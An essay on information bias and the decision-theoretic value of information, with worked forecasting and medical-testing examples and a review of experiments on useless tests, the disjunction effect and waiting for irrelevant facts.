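# Information bias and the demand for forecasts that cannot change a decision

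## When a forecast can change a decision and when it cannot

Information bias is the tendency to seek information even when it cannot affect what one does. In experiments, people choose medical tests for an invented disease even though no result would change the treatment, and they pay for answers they cannot use. Organizations do something similar when they commission a forecast on a matter the board has already settled. Whether any of this is a mistake depends on what the information would have been worth to someone who cared only about choosing well. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a precise way to calculate that value for a blood test, a sales forecast or an estimate of when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive.

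In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by choosing after learning something rather than before. If the best choice is the same whatever they learn, the value is zero. Economists call such information non-instrumental.

### Choosing now and choosing later

Take someone who must pick one act from a list without knowing the state of the world, and who could first look at a signal, such as a test result or a forecast. If they choose now, they take the act with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by how probable each one is. If they wait, they see the signal, revise their probabilities by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence) and take whichever act then looks best. They do not yet know which signal will come, so the worth of waiting is an average over all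 the signals that might. The value of information is the gap between the two:

value of information = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ E[payoff of a | s] − maxₐ E[payoff of a]

Here s ranges over the possible signals, P(s) is the probability of each, a ranges over the acts, and E[payoff of a | s] is the expected payoff of act a given signal s. If the signal always reveals the truth, the formula gives the expected value of perfect information, which is the most that any forecast on that question can be worth to the decision.

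*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) applies the same distinction to public health. Its model of a cut in traffic pollution predicts 375 fewer strokes a year, with a plausible range of roughly 120 to 800. The example assumes that the authorities will act only if they expect to prevent more than 500 strokes, so on present knowledge they do nothing. More research could still be worthwhile, because the true number may be above 500. If the threshold were 2,000, far above the plausible range, more research would be worth almost nothing, even though the model would be just as uncertain.

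Jackson and colleagues also consider someone who wants only a good estimate and has no decision to make. They measure the value of data in that case by how much it reduces the variance of the estimate, so almost any relevant data has some value. This may be why a forecaster, who is thinking about the estimate, can disagree in good faith with a sensible client, who is thinking about the decision, over whether a more precise number is worth buying.

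For a lone decision-maker, the value of information is never negative. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, though *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. The proof rests on the fact that a sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum. Someone who chooses now has to pick a single act, whatever the signal would have been. Someone who waits can pick a different act for each signal, or ignore the signal and pick the same act every time, so waiting keeps every plan they had and adds new ones. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to tax policy. A government that may set a separate tax regime in each American state can do at least as well as one that must impose a single regime on all fifty. The two do equally well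 only if one regime is best everywhere, and likewise the value of information is zero only if one act is best after every signal.

The guarantee concerns expectations, so a tip can still mislead in a particular case. Skyrms lists several conditions for the guarantee in *The Value of Knowledge*: looking must not change the thing looked at, the same acts must remain open afterwards, and the chooser must expect to update and choose correctly. He illustrates the first with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is. The guarantee also fails when other people react to the news. If everyone learned today whose house will burn down next year, nobody could buy fire insurance, and people who would have liked to share the risk would be worse off.

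*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem also does not carry over to people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number, as many people do when they think about an uncertain future. Ahmed and Salow describe another exception, a clock with one hand and no markings. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring minutes. If the true minute is odd, two of the three are even, and vice versa, so anyone who glances and then bets on odd or even will back the wrong side. Philosophers dispute whether a glance really narrows the position in this way. Ahmed and Salow would replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and to look only when looking is a way of doing that.

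In all these exceptions, information has negative value, and none of them gives decision value to a signal that would not change the action.

### A plant that the firm will build anyway

Suppose a risk-neutral firm is deciding whether to build a plant. The plant earns 60 if demand is high and loses 40 if demand is low; not building earns 0. The firm puts the chance of high demand at 70%, so building has an expected value of 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 40 = 30, and the firm builds.

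The firm's decision threshold is the probability of high demand, p, at which its best choice switches. Solving 60p = 40(1 − p) gives a threshold of 40%, so the firm should build only if the probability is higher than that. With perfect information the firm would build only when demand was going to be high, and would expect 0.7 × 60 = 42. Perfect information is therefore worth 42 − 30 = 12, all of it from avoiding a loss of 40 in the 30% of cases when demand is low.

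Now someone offers the firm a forecast that is right 70% of the time, whether demand will be high or low. A forecast of high demand raises the firm's probability of high demand from 70% to about 84%, and the firm builds. A forecast of low demand cuts it to 50%. A manager who changed their mind that much would probably feel they had learned something important. But 50% is still above 40%, so the firm builds either way and the forecast is worth nothing.

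A forecast of low demand can change the firm's decision only if it lowers the firm's estimated probability of high demand below 40%, which requires an accuracy above about 78%.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Chance of high demand after a forecast of low demand | Best act then | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 70% | build | 0 |
| 70% | 50% | build | 0 |
| 77.8% | 40% | either | 0 |
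| 80% | 37% | do not build | 1.2 |
| 90% | 21% | do not build | 6.6 |
| 100% | 0% | do not build | 12 |

The forecast is worth nothing to this firm partly because the firm already thinks high demand 70% likely. The same forecast would be worth 9.6 to a competitor with the same payoffs who thinks high demand only 40% likely. At 40% the competitor is indifferent between building and not building, so either result would settle its decision. With these payoffs, the forecast has some value to any firm that starts between about 22% and 61%. Below that range a firm would not build even after a forecast of high demand, and above it a firm would build even after a forecast of low demand.

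Pauker and Kassirer derived this kind of band for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They considered a doctor who could treat, withhold treatment or order a test that has risks of its own. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower cut-off, treat without testing if it is above an upper one, and test only if it is in between. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter from the US National Academies, has a case much like the plant. A patient whose chest pain follows the typical pattern has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at well under 76%, so for them the test cannot affect whether to treat.

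### Why a little information is usually worth nothing

Raising the accuracy of the plant forecast from 50% to 70% gains the firm nothing, while each percentage point above 77.8% gains it 0.54. With most goods, the first unit is worth the most. But the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that a very small amount of information is typically worth nothing, as with the plant forecast.

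A chooser acts differently only if their belief crosses a threshold. Unless their belief starts exactly at that threshold, a weak enough signal will not move it across, so their decision stays the same.

The formal version describes signals by a number θ, with θ = 0 for pure noise and higher values for more informative signals. It assumes finitely many states and signals, probabilities that vary smoothly with θ near zero, and a best act that shifts continuously away from a single starting act as information comes in. Under those conditions, the marginal value of information is zero at θ = 0. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extended the result to more general settings and concluded that if information costs anything, a buyer who chooses well will buy either a lot of it or none. They think the sufficient conditions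 are strong, but also that the effect is hard to rule out in any fairly general model.

Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, tested this logic on 156 students in Guatemala and California. Each student had to guess whether a jar was red or blue, knowing that 60 of its 100 balls matched its colour. Students saw four balls for free and could buy up to five more. If a student has seen three red balls and one blue, the chance that the jar is red is 9 in 13, or about 69%. Buying one or two more balls is pointless, because even two blue ones would only produce a tie, so the student should buy at least three or none. Other students had seen only two balls, both red, with the other two free balls still to come. The chance that their jar was red was also 9 in 13, but a single bought ball could change their guess. As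 the theory predicts, these students bought more.

One objection to the Radner-Stiglitz result concerns what "a small amount" of information means. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) measures the amount of information by how far it moves beliefs on average. On that measure, the first unit always has positive value if the decision-maker gets the most useful signal of each size, but it is almost always worth nothing if they get the least useful one.

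In the plant example, suppose an investigator usually finds nothing but, if demand is going to be low, has a 1% chance of finding conclusive proof of it. On average, the investigation changes the firm's belief very little. It is worth 0.3 × 0.01 × 40 = 0.12, which is tiny but more than the 70% forecast is worth. The Radner-Stiglitz result is therefore a good guide to forecasts that shift the probability by a few points each time, but a poor guide to inquiries that usually find nothing and occasionally settle the question.

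### Three meanings of "not worth having"

People who say a forecast is not worth having may mean different things, and a lot of argument about forecasts comes from mixing up these meanings.

They may mean that it has no decision value, that is, no possible result would lead this person to act differently. This is the strongest claim, and it holds even if the forecast is free. It is also the easiest to check, at least in principle, by listing the possible results, working out the probability after each, and seeing whether any falls on the other side of the threshold. No possible result of the 70% forecast moves the probability across it.

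Or they may mean that the forecast has some decision value but costs more than that. The 90% forecast is worth 6.6 to the firm. If the forecaster charges 8, the firm should decline, though a manager who wants the forecast is right that it is relevant and should take it if it is free. Jackson and colleagues call the value of a study minus its cost the expected net benefit of sampling. The expected value of perfect information, which is 12 here, is a useful first screen, since the firm can turn away any forecaster who charges more than that without asking how good the forecasts are. Dymock, Marsh and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, build the same screen into clinical trials, which stop recruiting if even perfect information would be worth less than the next stage costs. They also count what patients gain or lose under existing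 treatments while the trial runs. Similarly, when a forecast holds up a decision, the loss from the delay could easily exceed the fee.

Finally, the forecast may have no value for the decision at hand but some value elsewhere. This can happen in a few ways, and the plant can illustrate each.

A forecast that cannot change the current decision may still affect a later one. Suppose the firm can get two independent forecasts, each right 70% of the time. Either one alone is worth nothing. But if both are for low demand, the chance of high demand falls to 30% and the firm does not build. This possibility makes the pair worth 2.1. Dymock and colleagues allow for this in trials, where the next batch of patients may not justify its cost if the trial must then stop, but may justify it if the trial can continue.

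A forecast may look useless because the list of options is too short. Suppose the firm could also build a small plant that earns 30 if demand is high and loses 5 if it is low. At a 70% chance of high demand, the big plant is still the better choice, with an expected 30 against 19.5. But a forecast of low demand that is 70% accurate lowers that chance to 50%, where the small plant wins by 12.5 to 10. The previously useless forecast is now worth about 1, because it could lead the firm to build small.

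A forecast that cannot change the firm's decision may still change someone else's. A supplier considering a depot next to the plant would gain 40 if demand is high and lose 60 if it is low, so opening the depot is worthwhile only if the chance of high demand is above 60%. Bad news from the 70% forecast would lower the supplier's estimate of that chance from 70% to 50%, and the supplier would not open the depot. The forecast is therefore worth 4.2 to the supplier, though it is worth nothing to the firm. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2020), in *Rational inattention and timing of information provision*, suggest that a similar effect may explain the rule that jurors must not discuss a case until they have heard all the evidence. Expecting to learn more later gives each juror a reason to pay attention now, which does not improve that juror's own judgment but may help the others.

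Claims of this last kind are often true, but they are also the easiest to make about a useless forecast, because one can always mention some later decision or some other person. The calculation needs an actual small plant with its payoffs, or an actual supplier with a threshold at 60%. The supplier's 4.2 gives the supplier a reason to pay for the forecast, but it gives the firm a reason only if the firm cares about the supplier or can recover the money.

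## Medical tests that cannot change the treatment

A doctor who orders a test that cannot change the treatment is like the firm that buys the 70% forecast and builds anyway. The firm needed Bayes's rule to work out that the forecast was worthless, but a medical test can be shown to be useless with simpler reasoning. In *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988) gave subjects a medical problem that requires only some counting, and many still wanted the test.

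### The globoma problem

Subjects in an experiment considered a patient whose symptoms and history point to a disease called globoma, with a probability of about 80%. If she does not have globoma, she has either popitis or flapemia. All three diseases are fictitious, so nobody could answer from medical knowledge. Each has its own treatment, which does nothing for the other two. A test called the ET scan is always positive in patients with popitis, always negative in patients with flapemia, and equally likely to be positive or negative in patients with globoma. Subjects had to say whether they would do the scan if it was the only test they could do, and why. Many said they would, even if it was costly.

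If popitis and flapemia are equally common, then of 100 such patients, 80 have globoma, 10 have popitis and 10 have flapemia. The scan is positive for 40 of the patients with globoma and all 10 with popitis. It is negative for the other 40 with globoma and all 10 with flapemia. So 40 of the 50 patients with each result have globoma. The chance of globoma stays at 80% whatever the result, and the doctor treats for globoma every time.

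The problem is silent on how the remaining 20% divides between popitis and flapemia, but the answer is the same for any split. If 5 out of 100 patients have popitis and 15 have flapemia, the probability of globoma is 40/45, or 89%, after a positive result and 40/55, or 73%, after a negative one. The probability of globoma can fall lowest when one of the other two diseases accounts for all 20 patients. If that disease is popitis, globoma still has a probability of 40/60, or two thirds, after a positive result, and it is certain after a negative one.

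The doctor does learn something from the scan. With an even split, a positive result rules out flapemia and doubles the chance of popitis from 10% to 20%. The mistake is to ask only whether the doctor would know more about the patient, without asking which treatment the patient would get after each result.

### Congruence, information and certainty

Baron and colleagues described three tendencies: congruence, information and certainty. Each can make a test look better than it is, but for a different reason.

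Congruence is the tendency to test a favoured hypothesis by looking for a result that it predicts, without asking how often the same result would occur if the hypothesis were false. A test that is positive in 90% of patients with globoma is useless for distinguishing it from popitis and flapemia if it is also positive in 90% of patients with those diseases. When researchers asked 65 senior medical students to choose the symptom information that would help them decide between two diagnoses, 83% failed to choose what Bayes's rule requires, and most looked for data about one disease and ignored the other. Baron and colleagues found that people took more account of the alternative when a question mentioned both hypotheses instead of one.

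The second tendency is information bias itself. The third, certainty, is a preference for tests that could prove or completely rule out a diagnosis over tests that shift the probabilities more usefully but cannot settle the diagnosis.

The globoma problem separates the first tendency from the other two. Patients with globoma are no more likely to test positive than anyone else in the example, so a person who wants a result that fits globoma has no reason to choose the scan. The problem does not cleanly separate information from certainty, because any result rules out either popitis or flapemia for certain, and that certainty may be what attracts people. A few hypothetical variants of the test, applied to the same 100 patients with an even split, would separate the tendencies. The last column assumes that each treatment always cures its own disease.

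| Test | Positive in globoma | Positive in popitis | Positive in flapemia | Patients cured out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | – | 80 |
| ET scan | 50% | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Blurred ET scan | 50% | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Test that fits globoma | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80 |
| Test that sorts patients | 5% | 90% | 10% | 85 |
| Test that rarely proves popitis | 0% | 20% | 0% | 82 |

Someone who wants the blurred scan cannot be seeking certainty, because none of its results rules out any of the diseases, so information bias is the likely explanation. Someone who prefers the test that fits globoma to the test that sorts patients is showing congruence bias, since the sorting test usually comes out negative if globoma is the right diagnosis. Someone who prefers the test that occasionally proves popitis to the sorting test gives up three cures in every hundred patients for a chance of being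 certain.

### Reasons a sensible person might want the scan

The calculation takes the problem as stated, but subjects may have thought of the scan as a first step, with a second test to follow if it came out positive. That would be a good reason for ordering a scan in a hospital, and a similar reason applied to the firm that could get two forecasts. The question rules out this reading, because the scan is the only test the doctor can do.

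The scan could still help a doctor who treats for globoma first and needs to choose another treatment if that fails. In the even case, 20 of the 100 patients do not have globoma. Without the scan, the doctor would have to guess between the two remaining treatments and would guess wrong for about 10 of these patients. But the doctor could avoid the same 10 mistakes with a fifth of the scans by scanning only the 20 patients for whom the first treatment failed. Scanning everyone at the start makes sense only if the scan is nearly free or if delaying the second treatment would do harm.

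Subjects may also have wanted the scan because they doubted the 80%. That doubt seems reasonable, since doctors' probabilities are often rough, but the scan helps only if the figure is far too high. With an even split, globoma remains the best bet after either result as long as its probability is above 50%. If it is really 40%, with 30% for each of the others, then treating everyone for globoma cures 40 patients in 100, while treating according to the scan cures 60. So a subject who suspected that the true figure was close to 40% was right to want the scan, but being unsure whether it was 70% or 90% was not a good reason to want it. The scan can't be used to check the 80% figure either, because with an even split half of all patients test positive whatever the share with globoma.

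There is also no hint in the problem that any of the diseases is worse than the others. If missing popitis or flapemia were more than four times as bad as missing globoma, a 20% chance of popitis after a positive scan would be enough to switch the treatment, and the scan would be worth having. Doctors often face this situation, since the unlikely disease may be the deadly one. A subject who reasoned this way in the experiment was giving a sensible answer to a slightly different question.

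Finally, some subjects may have assumed that good doctors order tests, or that nobody would describe a scan in such detail unless it was useful. Real doctors also have a motive to test because a test on file protects them if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong. Asking subjects to explain their answers lets them mention reasons like these. Many were also willing to pay for a costly scan, which counts against the idea that they were just being thorough because testing was free.

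Each of these defences depends on an assumption that the problem omits or rules out, so information bias still seems the best explanation for at least some of the answers. The experiment is weaker evidence about how doctors behave with patients, because doctors usually have a second test, an uncertain probability and a disease they are afraid of missing.

### Doctors who test past their own thresholds

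One way to avoid these problems is to ask doctors how much evidence they would consider enough, and then see whether they stop there. Allman, Steinberg and colleagues (1985), in *Physician tolerance for uncertainty*, did this with 42 physicians who had ordered 62 liver-spleen scans to look for cancer that might have spread. Before the results came back, each physician estimated the probability of metastasis in the liver, and said what the estimate and the plan for the patient would be after each of the most common results. The physicians also gave a high and a low probability at which they would stop investigating.

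Thirteen of the 42 (31%) wanted absolute certainty before concluding that the cancer had spread. Half planned further investigation even when the probability they estimated had reached one of their own cut-offs.

Suppose a doctor is 95% sure that a patient has metastases and would treat at any probability above 50%. A further test that is right 90% of the time would raise the probability to 99.4% if positive and lower it to 68% if negative. The doctor would treat in either case, so the test has no value for that decision. A second positive result would bring the probability to about 99.9%, but no number of imperfect tests would bring it to 100%, so a doctor who demands certainty can go on ordering tests indefinitely.

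Planning more tests after reaching one's own cut-off looks like information bias, and the physicians could not object that the researchers had imposed the threshold, because they had chosen it themselves. But physicians who had never put a number on their cut-offs may have improvised them for the interviewer, so their plans may be a better guide to what they thought. A later test may also answer a different question, such as where the cancer started or which drug would work against it. The stopping points that Allman and colleagues recorded are also not quite the thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer had derived five years earlier, because a physician may stop investigating at any level of confidence, even one that has little to do with treatment. Allman and colleagues suggested that paying more attention to thresholds might help physicians see how much uncertainty they could tolerate and how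 much of it a test could remove.

Four years later, in the commentary *Our stubborn quest for diagnostic certainty*, Kassirer (1989) blamed discomfort with uncertainty for much overuse of tests, and thought this overuse led to waste and worse care. He presented no new study, but his explanation fits the 31% who would settle for nothing less than certainty.

### Tests that look useful because the probabilities are wrong

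More recent work suggests another explanation, that many doctors who order useless tests think the tests will change something. The review *Why clinicians overtest* (2020) found, in 12 articles, two main errors of judgment behind unnecessary testing. One is availability bias, or judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Clinicians who had recently had a bad experience, such as making a mistake, tested more aggressively. There is also some evidence that clinicians order more tests after one has proved useful. The second error is base-rate neglect, or reading a test result without allowing for how likely the disease was beforehand. In one survey in the review, 10% of physicians thought that a positive result was equally reliable in screening, where few people have the disease, and in diagnosis, where many do. For a test that is right 90% of the time, a positive result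 means a 90% chance of disease if half the people tested have it, but only about 8% if one in a hundred does.

Either error could produce the popular answer to the globoma problem without any taste for useless information. A subject who forgets the 80% and treats the three diseases as equally likely would calculate that a patient with a positive scan has a two-thirds chance of having popitis. That subject would change the treatment after a positive scan, and so would think the scan worth paying for. A doctor who has just missed a case of popitis might put its probability at 40%, with globoma at 50% and flapemia at 10%. Out of 100 such patients, 40 with popitis and 25 with globoma would have a positive scan, so a positive result would make popitis the more likely diagnosis.

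Someone may want a worthless test despite knowing that the result will not matter, or because they wrongly think it will. Asking what the person would do after each result, as Allman and colleagues did, distinguishes the two cases. Showing a doctor the correct probabilities should fix the second mistake but would not help with the first.

Clinicians do get these probabilities wrong. Daniel Morgan of the University of Maryland School of Medicine and colleagues gave 553 physicians, nurses and physician assistants in eight US states four clinical scenarios and asked how likely a disease was in each. Respondents put the chances too high, according to *Doctors overestimate disease likelihood in common clinical scenarios*, a medical press report in the limbic. Morgan and colleagues thought this may lead to overtesting and overtreatment. Pauker and Kassirer's band shows how both could happen. Suppose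 testing makes sense between a 10% and a 60% chance of disease. If the true chance is 5% and the doctor believes it is 30%, the doctor orders a test the patient does not need. If the doctor believes it is 70%, the patient gets the treatment without a test.

Clinicians can also overestimate how much a test result should change their estimate of the chance of disease. In *Overestimation of test effects in clinical judgment*, 50 health professionals at a university hospital, 29 of them physicians, considered a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old patient with a breast lump. They estimated the chance of cancer before and after a mammogram, and how accurate mammograms are. They changed their estimates more than their own assumptions justified, whether or not those assumptions were correct. Someone who makes this mistake will expect a result to move the chance of disease past the treatment threshold when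 it would stay well short.

### When the patient wants to know

Whether a test can change the treatment depends on what the patient cares about, which doctors sometimes fail to consider. Decision analysts have modelled the search for hidden metastases before surgery in people whose lung cancer looks operable. By the usual measures of a test's efficacy, nobody should have the search, but many people should once the model includes how patients feel about dying from the operation. If a patient would risk surgery with a 10% chance that the cancer has already spread, but not with a 40% chance, a scan may well change the decision. The scan is worthless for a patient who would have the operation in either case.

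Other patients want results that nobody can interpret. *How behavioral economics can help to avoid 'The last mile problem'* (2015), on whole genome sequencing, describes surveys in which many people wanted all their genetic results, even those whose meaning was unknown. Some patients in the MedSeq Project, a study of genome sequencing, said they would take ambiguous findings to other doctors for a second opinion. Six months after disclosure, 6 of 18 participants had shared their genetic information with another doctor. The group is small, and sharing results is not the same as having an unnecessary procedure, but it could lead to one. The paper proposes that clinicians disclose by default only the results they think a patient can act on, and give the rest to anyone who asks. Patients who care about knowing could still get everything, so the default would mostly affect those who had said yes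 to "all results" without much thought.

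## How waiting for information changes the choice

A useless scan wastes time and money without necessarily changing the treatment. The doctor can see from the result that globoma is still the most likely diagnosis and treat for it. But people who have waited for a useless fact often act on it. The delay then harms them, and so does making a choice they would not have made if they had known the fact from the start.

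### Paying to learn an exam result

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and felt run-down. They could buy a very cheap Christmas holiday in Hawaii, but the offer would end the next day, one day before the grade came out. They could buy the holiday, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open until they knew the grade. Other students read the same story with the grade already known.

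| What the student knows | Buys | Turns it down | Pays $5 to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Not yet known | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Most students would buy the Hawaii trip after a pass and most would buy it after a fail, but fewer than a third bought it before they knew the grade. The students who would go to celebrate could be different people from those who would go to recover. Paying $5 to wait would make sense for both groups, because the grade would change what they did. To test this, Tversky and Shafir asked another group about both outcomes, and about two thirds made the same choice in each. So at most about a third would have used the grade to decide, but 61% paid to wait for it.

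The disjunction effect occurs when people wait to learn an outcome, or choose differently while it is unknown, even though they would make the same choice whichever way it turned out. It breaks a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. Savage's example was a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy whether the Republican or the Democrat won, so he should buy now. Tversky and Shafir thought that people break the rule because they are reluctant to think through each outcome and because they want a reason for what they do. A student who has passed an exam has a reason to go to Hawaii, and so does one who has failed, but a student who does not know the grade has neither reason.

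### Which problems held up

Tversky and Shafir found the same effect in a problem where people had no option to wait for the result. People imagined that they had just played a gamble with even odds of winning $200 or losing $100, and said whether they would play it again. Of 98 people who answered every version, 69% said they would play again after a win and 59% after a loss, but only 36% said they would if they did not know the result of the first gamble.

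The gambling result has replicated poorly. Kuhberger, Komunska and Perner (2001), in *The Disjunction Effect*, found no significant effect with the original stakes converted into Austrian schillings, with smaller stakes, or with real money. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020), in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, ran the problem online with 1,119 people. They found the effect only among more risk-averse people who had answered the versions with a known result first. When the version with an unknown result came first, more risk-averse people gambled more in it than in the known versions.

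In a version of the original experiment where separate groups answered each question, 69% would play after a win, 57% after a loss and 38% without knowing the result. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024) show in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability* that these numbers, which researchers have read as inconsistent, need not be. If 69% would play after a win and 57% after a loss, at least 69 + 57 − 100 = 26% would play in both cases. The sure-thing principle requires only that those 26% also play without knowing the result, and 38% did, so everyone in the experiment could have been consistent. The better evidence of inconsistency comes from the 98 people who answered every version, 30 of whom broke the principle.

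The holiday problem has replicated better than the gamble. Ziano and colleagues (2021) repeated both problems with 890 people online and measured each effect with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For paying to know the grade in the holiday problem, V was 0.30, compared with 0.22 in the original study. For the gamble, V fell from 0.26 to 0.11, and the confidence interval for the new result included zero. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". That is fair for the two problems together, but the holiday problem, which replicated, is the one that resembles commissioning a forecast.

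People who wait may not be waiting for the information. In the holiday problem, 30% paid the $5 to wait even though they already knew the grade. Tykocinski and Ruffle (2003) found that many people choose to wait when waiting will tell them nothing, and that those who wait are less confident. In *Weighing waiting*, Duncan, Wengrovitz and colleagues (2007) asked students about a course that would be taught by either a popular professor or a less popular one. With plenty of seats left, 48% put off choosing when they did not know who would teach, and 32% did so when they already knew it would be the less popular professor. With 40 students in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. With one seat left, 21% of those who knew still put off choosing, and none of those who did not know did.

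So some of the apparent demand for information is a demand for time, or a wish to feel surer. That weakens the holiday problem as evidence of information bias, though the delay still changes nothing for most of the people who pay the fee.

### Knowing a fact and waiting for it

If people who wait for information then choose what they would have chosen anyway, waiting only delays the choice. Bastardi and Shafir (1998) tested whether they do in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*. In each problem, one group learned a fact at the start and then chose. A separate group read that the fact was still uncertain, and could choose at once or wait. Everyone who waited then learned the same fact as the first group. If waiting itself has no effect, the two groups should end up making the same choices.

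In one problem, participants played a loan officer considering a mortgage for a recent graduate who had a stable, well-paid job but had left a $5,000 charge card debt unpaid for three months. When participants knew the amount from the start, 29% approved the mortgage and 71% rejected it. In the other version, conflicting reports put the debt at either $5,000 or $25,000, and participants could decide immediately or wait for the correct figure. Most people who would reject the applicant over $5,000 would also do so over $25,000 (92% rejected the larger debt), so the correct figure was useless to them. Even so, 75% of participants waited for it, and 72% of those who waited approved the loan after learning that the debt was $5,000. Including the few who approved without waiting, 56% approved the loan, almost double the 29% in the first group.

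The percentages in the last two columns below include everyone, even those who chose at once, so the differences between the groups can't come from the kind of people who chose to wait.

| Choice, and the fact that everyone who waited learned | Waited | Made this choice if they knew from the start | Made this choice if the fact was uncertain at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a course, taught by the less popular professor | 56% | 82% | 71% |
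| Admit a college applicant, who has a B average and not an A | 74% | 57% | 46% |
| Buy a half-price CD player, despite a $90 repair bill | 69% | 91% | 55% |
| Enter a raffle for a tape player, which costs the winner $30 and not $10 | 32% | 57% | 23% |
| Accept $2 out of $10 from another player, who could have offered $5 | 43% | 80% | 65% |

The last two problems involved real goods and real money, so their results can't be put down to people being careless with imaginary loans. In the last one, a player who rejected the $2 got nothing. The raffle is weaker evidence because only 45 students took part. More than half of those facing the uncertain price also turned the raffle down at once, so the uncertainty put them off before they had waited for any information.

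Waiting for information can also change clinicians' choices. In *The Beguiling Pursuit of More Information*, Redelmeier, Shafir and Aujla (2001) asked dialysis nurses whether they would donate a kidney to a relative. The share willing to donate was 44% when nurses were told at once that they were a suitable match, and 65% when they first decided to be tested and then learned that they matched. Similar gaps appeared among urologists deciding on surgery for prostate cancer and academic physicians deciding how to manage acute chest pain.

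Another possible explanation for the nurses' answers is that agreeing to a test is already a step towards donating, and a nurse might find it hard to back out after a positive result. It is also hard to call the higher figure a mistake, but the answers should have been the same for the same kidney and the same relative, and they were not. Shafir is an author of both papers, so the claim that waiting changes the final choice has less independent support than the claim that people wait. Duncan and colleagues, for instance, ended their experiments once people had decided whether to wait.

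### Why a fact that people sought becomes a reason

Bastardi and Shafir argue that seeking a fact draws attention to it, so people give it more weight than if they had known it from the start. They also argue that people compare the fact with what it might have been, and that this comparison suggests which choice it supports. Someone who waited to hear whether the debt was $5,000 or $25,000 and learned it was $5,000 naturally approves the loan, since otherwise the wait would have been pointless.

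The researchers tested the role of contrast by changing the alternative and keeping the debt at $5,000. When people had waited to learn whether the debt was $5,000 or $1,000, the $5,000 was bad news and only 29% approved the loan, compared with 72% when it was good news. When the alternative was a $25,000 debt only a week overdue, it was unclear which was worse, and people split almost evenly on whether to approve the loan. In a version that mentioned no amounts in advance, waiting made no significant difference, though only 61 people answered it.

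The CD player scenario separates the effect of seeking a fact from the effect of reading that it was uncertain. Of those who knew about the repair bill from the start, 91% bought the player. When the story raised the uncertainty and then resolved it before the choice, 75% bought it. When people could wait for the answer, 55% bought it. When the option to wait mentioned that the shops were already closed, about as many people waited, but 77% bought the player in the end. So people who waited to find out about the bill often let it decide the purchase, while those who waited for some other reason mostly ignored it.

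This suggests that people work out what they want partly from what they have done, just as they would work out what a stranger wants. When participants predicted another loan officer's decision about the $5,000 debt, 70% expected approval from an officer who had waited to find out the amount, but only 20% expected it from one who had known the amount all along.

People don't seem to check whether a fact could affect their decision before they wait for it. A shopper whose purchase depends on a repair bill has some cut-off above which the bill is too high. If the cut-off is between $0 and $90, the shopper has no reason to wait to find out whether the bill is $90 or $180. Each shopper therefore has a reason to wait for at most one of two facts, whether the bill is $0 or $90 or whether it is $90 or $180, and the shares who wait in the two cases should add up to at most 100%. But about 70% waited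 in the first case and 92% in the second.

Ordinary reasoning about the value of information does not predict any of this. In its formula, a signal affects the choice only by changing the expected payoff of each act, so how the signal arrived makes no difference. Two loan officers who both know that the debt is $5,000 face the same payoffs and should do the same thing, however each of them learned it. An officer who would reject the applicant either way gains nothing by waiting. If waiting is free, the officer also loses nothing, provided the officer can ignore the answer, as Good's proof assumes.

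Economists call the assumption that people can ignore unhelpful information free disposal. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) describes another case where it fails. People hired agents to predict how well uninformed people would perform. Most chose informed agents over uninformed ones and earned less as a result.

Bastardi and Shafir point out that the loan problem has only one version in which the officer simply knows the debt, but any number in which the officer waits to learn it. Across the versions with waiting, approval rates among those who waited ranged from 29% to 72%. It is hard to see which of these rates would reflect people's true preferences, even if those who seek a fact have thought harder about it. Bastardi and Shafir do allow that seeking a fact can improve a choice if people would otherwise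 give it too little weight. For example, a doctor who tends to skim past abnormal results might do better after having to chase one.

### What this means for someone who commissions a forecast

The firm in the opening example should build the plant whether the 70% forecast predicts high or low demand. Buying the forecast can still cost the firm more than the fee if the managers, having waited for it, feel that they must have waited for a reason. Suppose they cancel the plant when the forecast predicts low demand, which happens 42% of the time. The chance of high demand is then 50%, so building would still have earned an expected 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. Cancelling therefore costs the firm 0.42 × 10 = 4.2 on average, on top of the fee and any cost of the delay.

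Managers who always obey a forecast lose more when it is less accurate. They lose 9.6 if it is right 60% of the time and 15 if it is a coin toss. The usual defence of a weak forecast, that it can't hurt to have it, holds only for managers who can ignore it.

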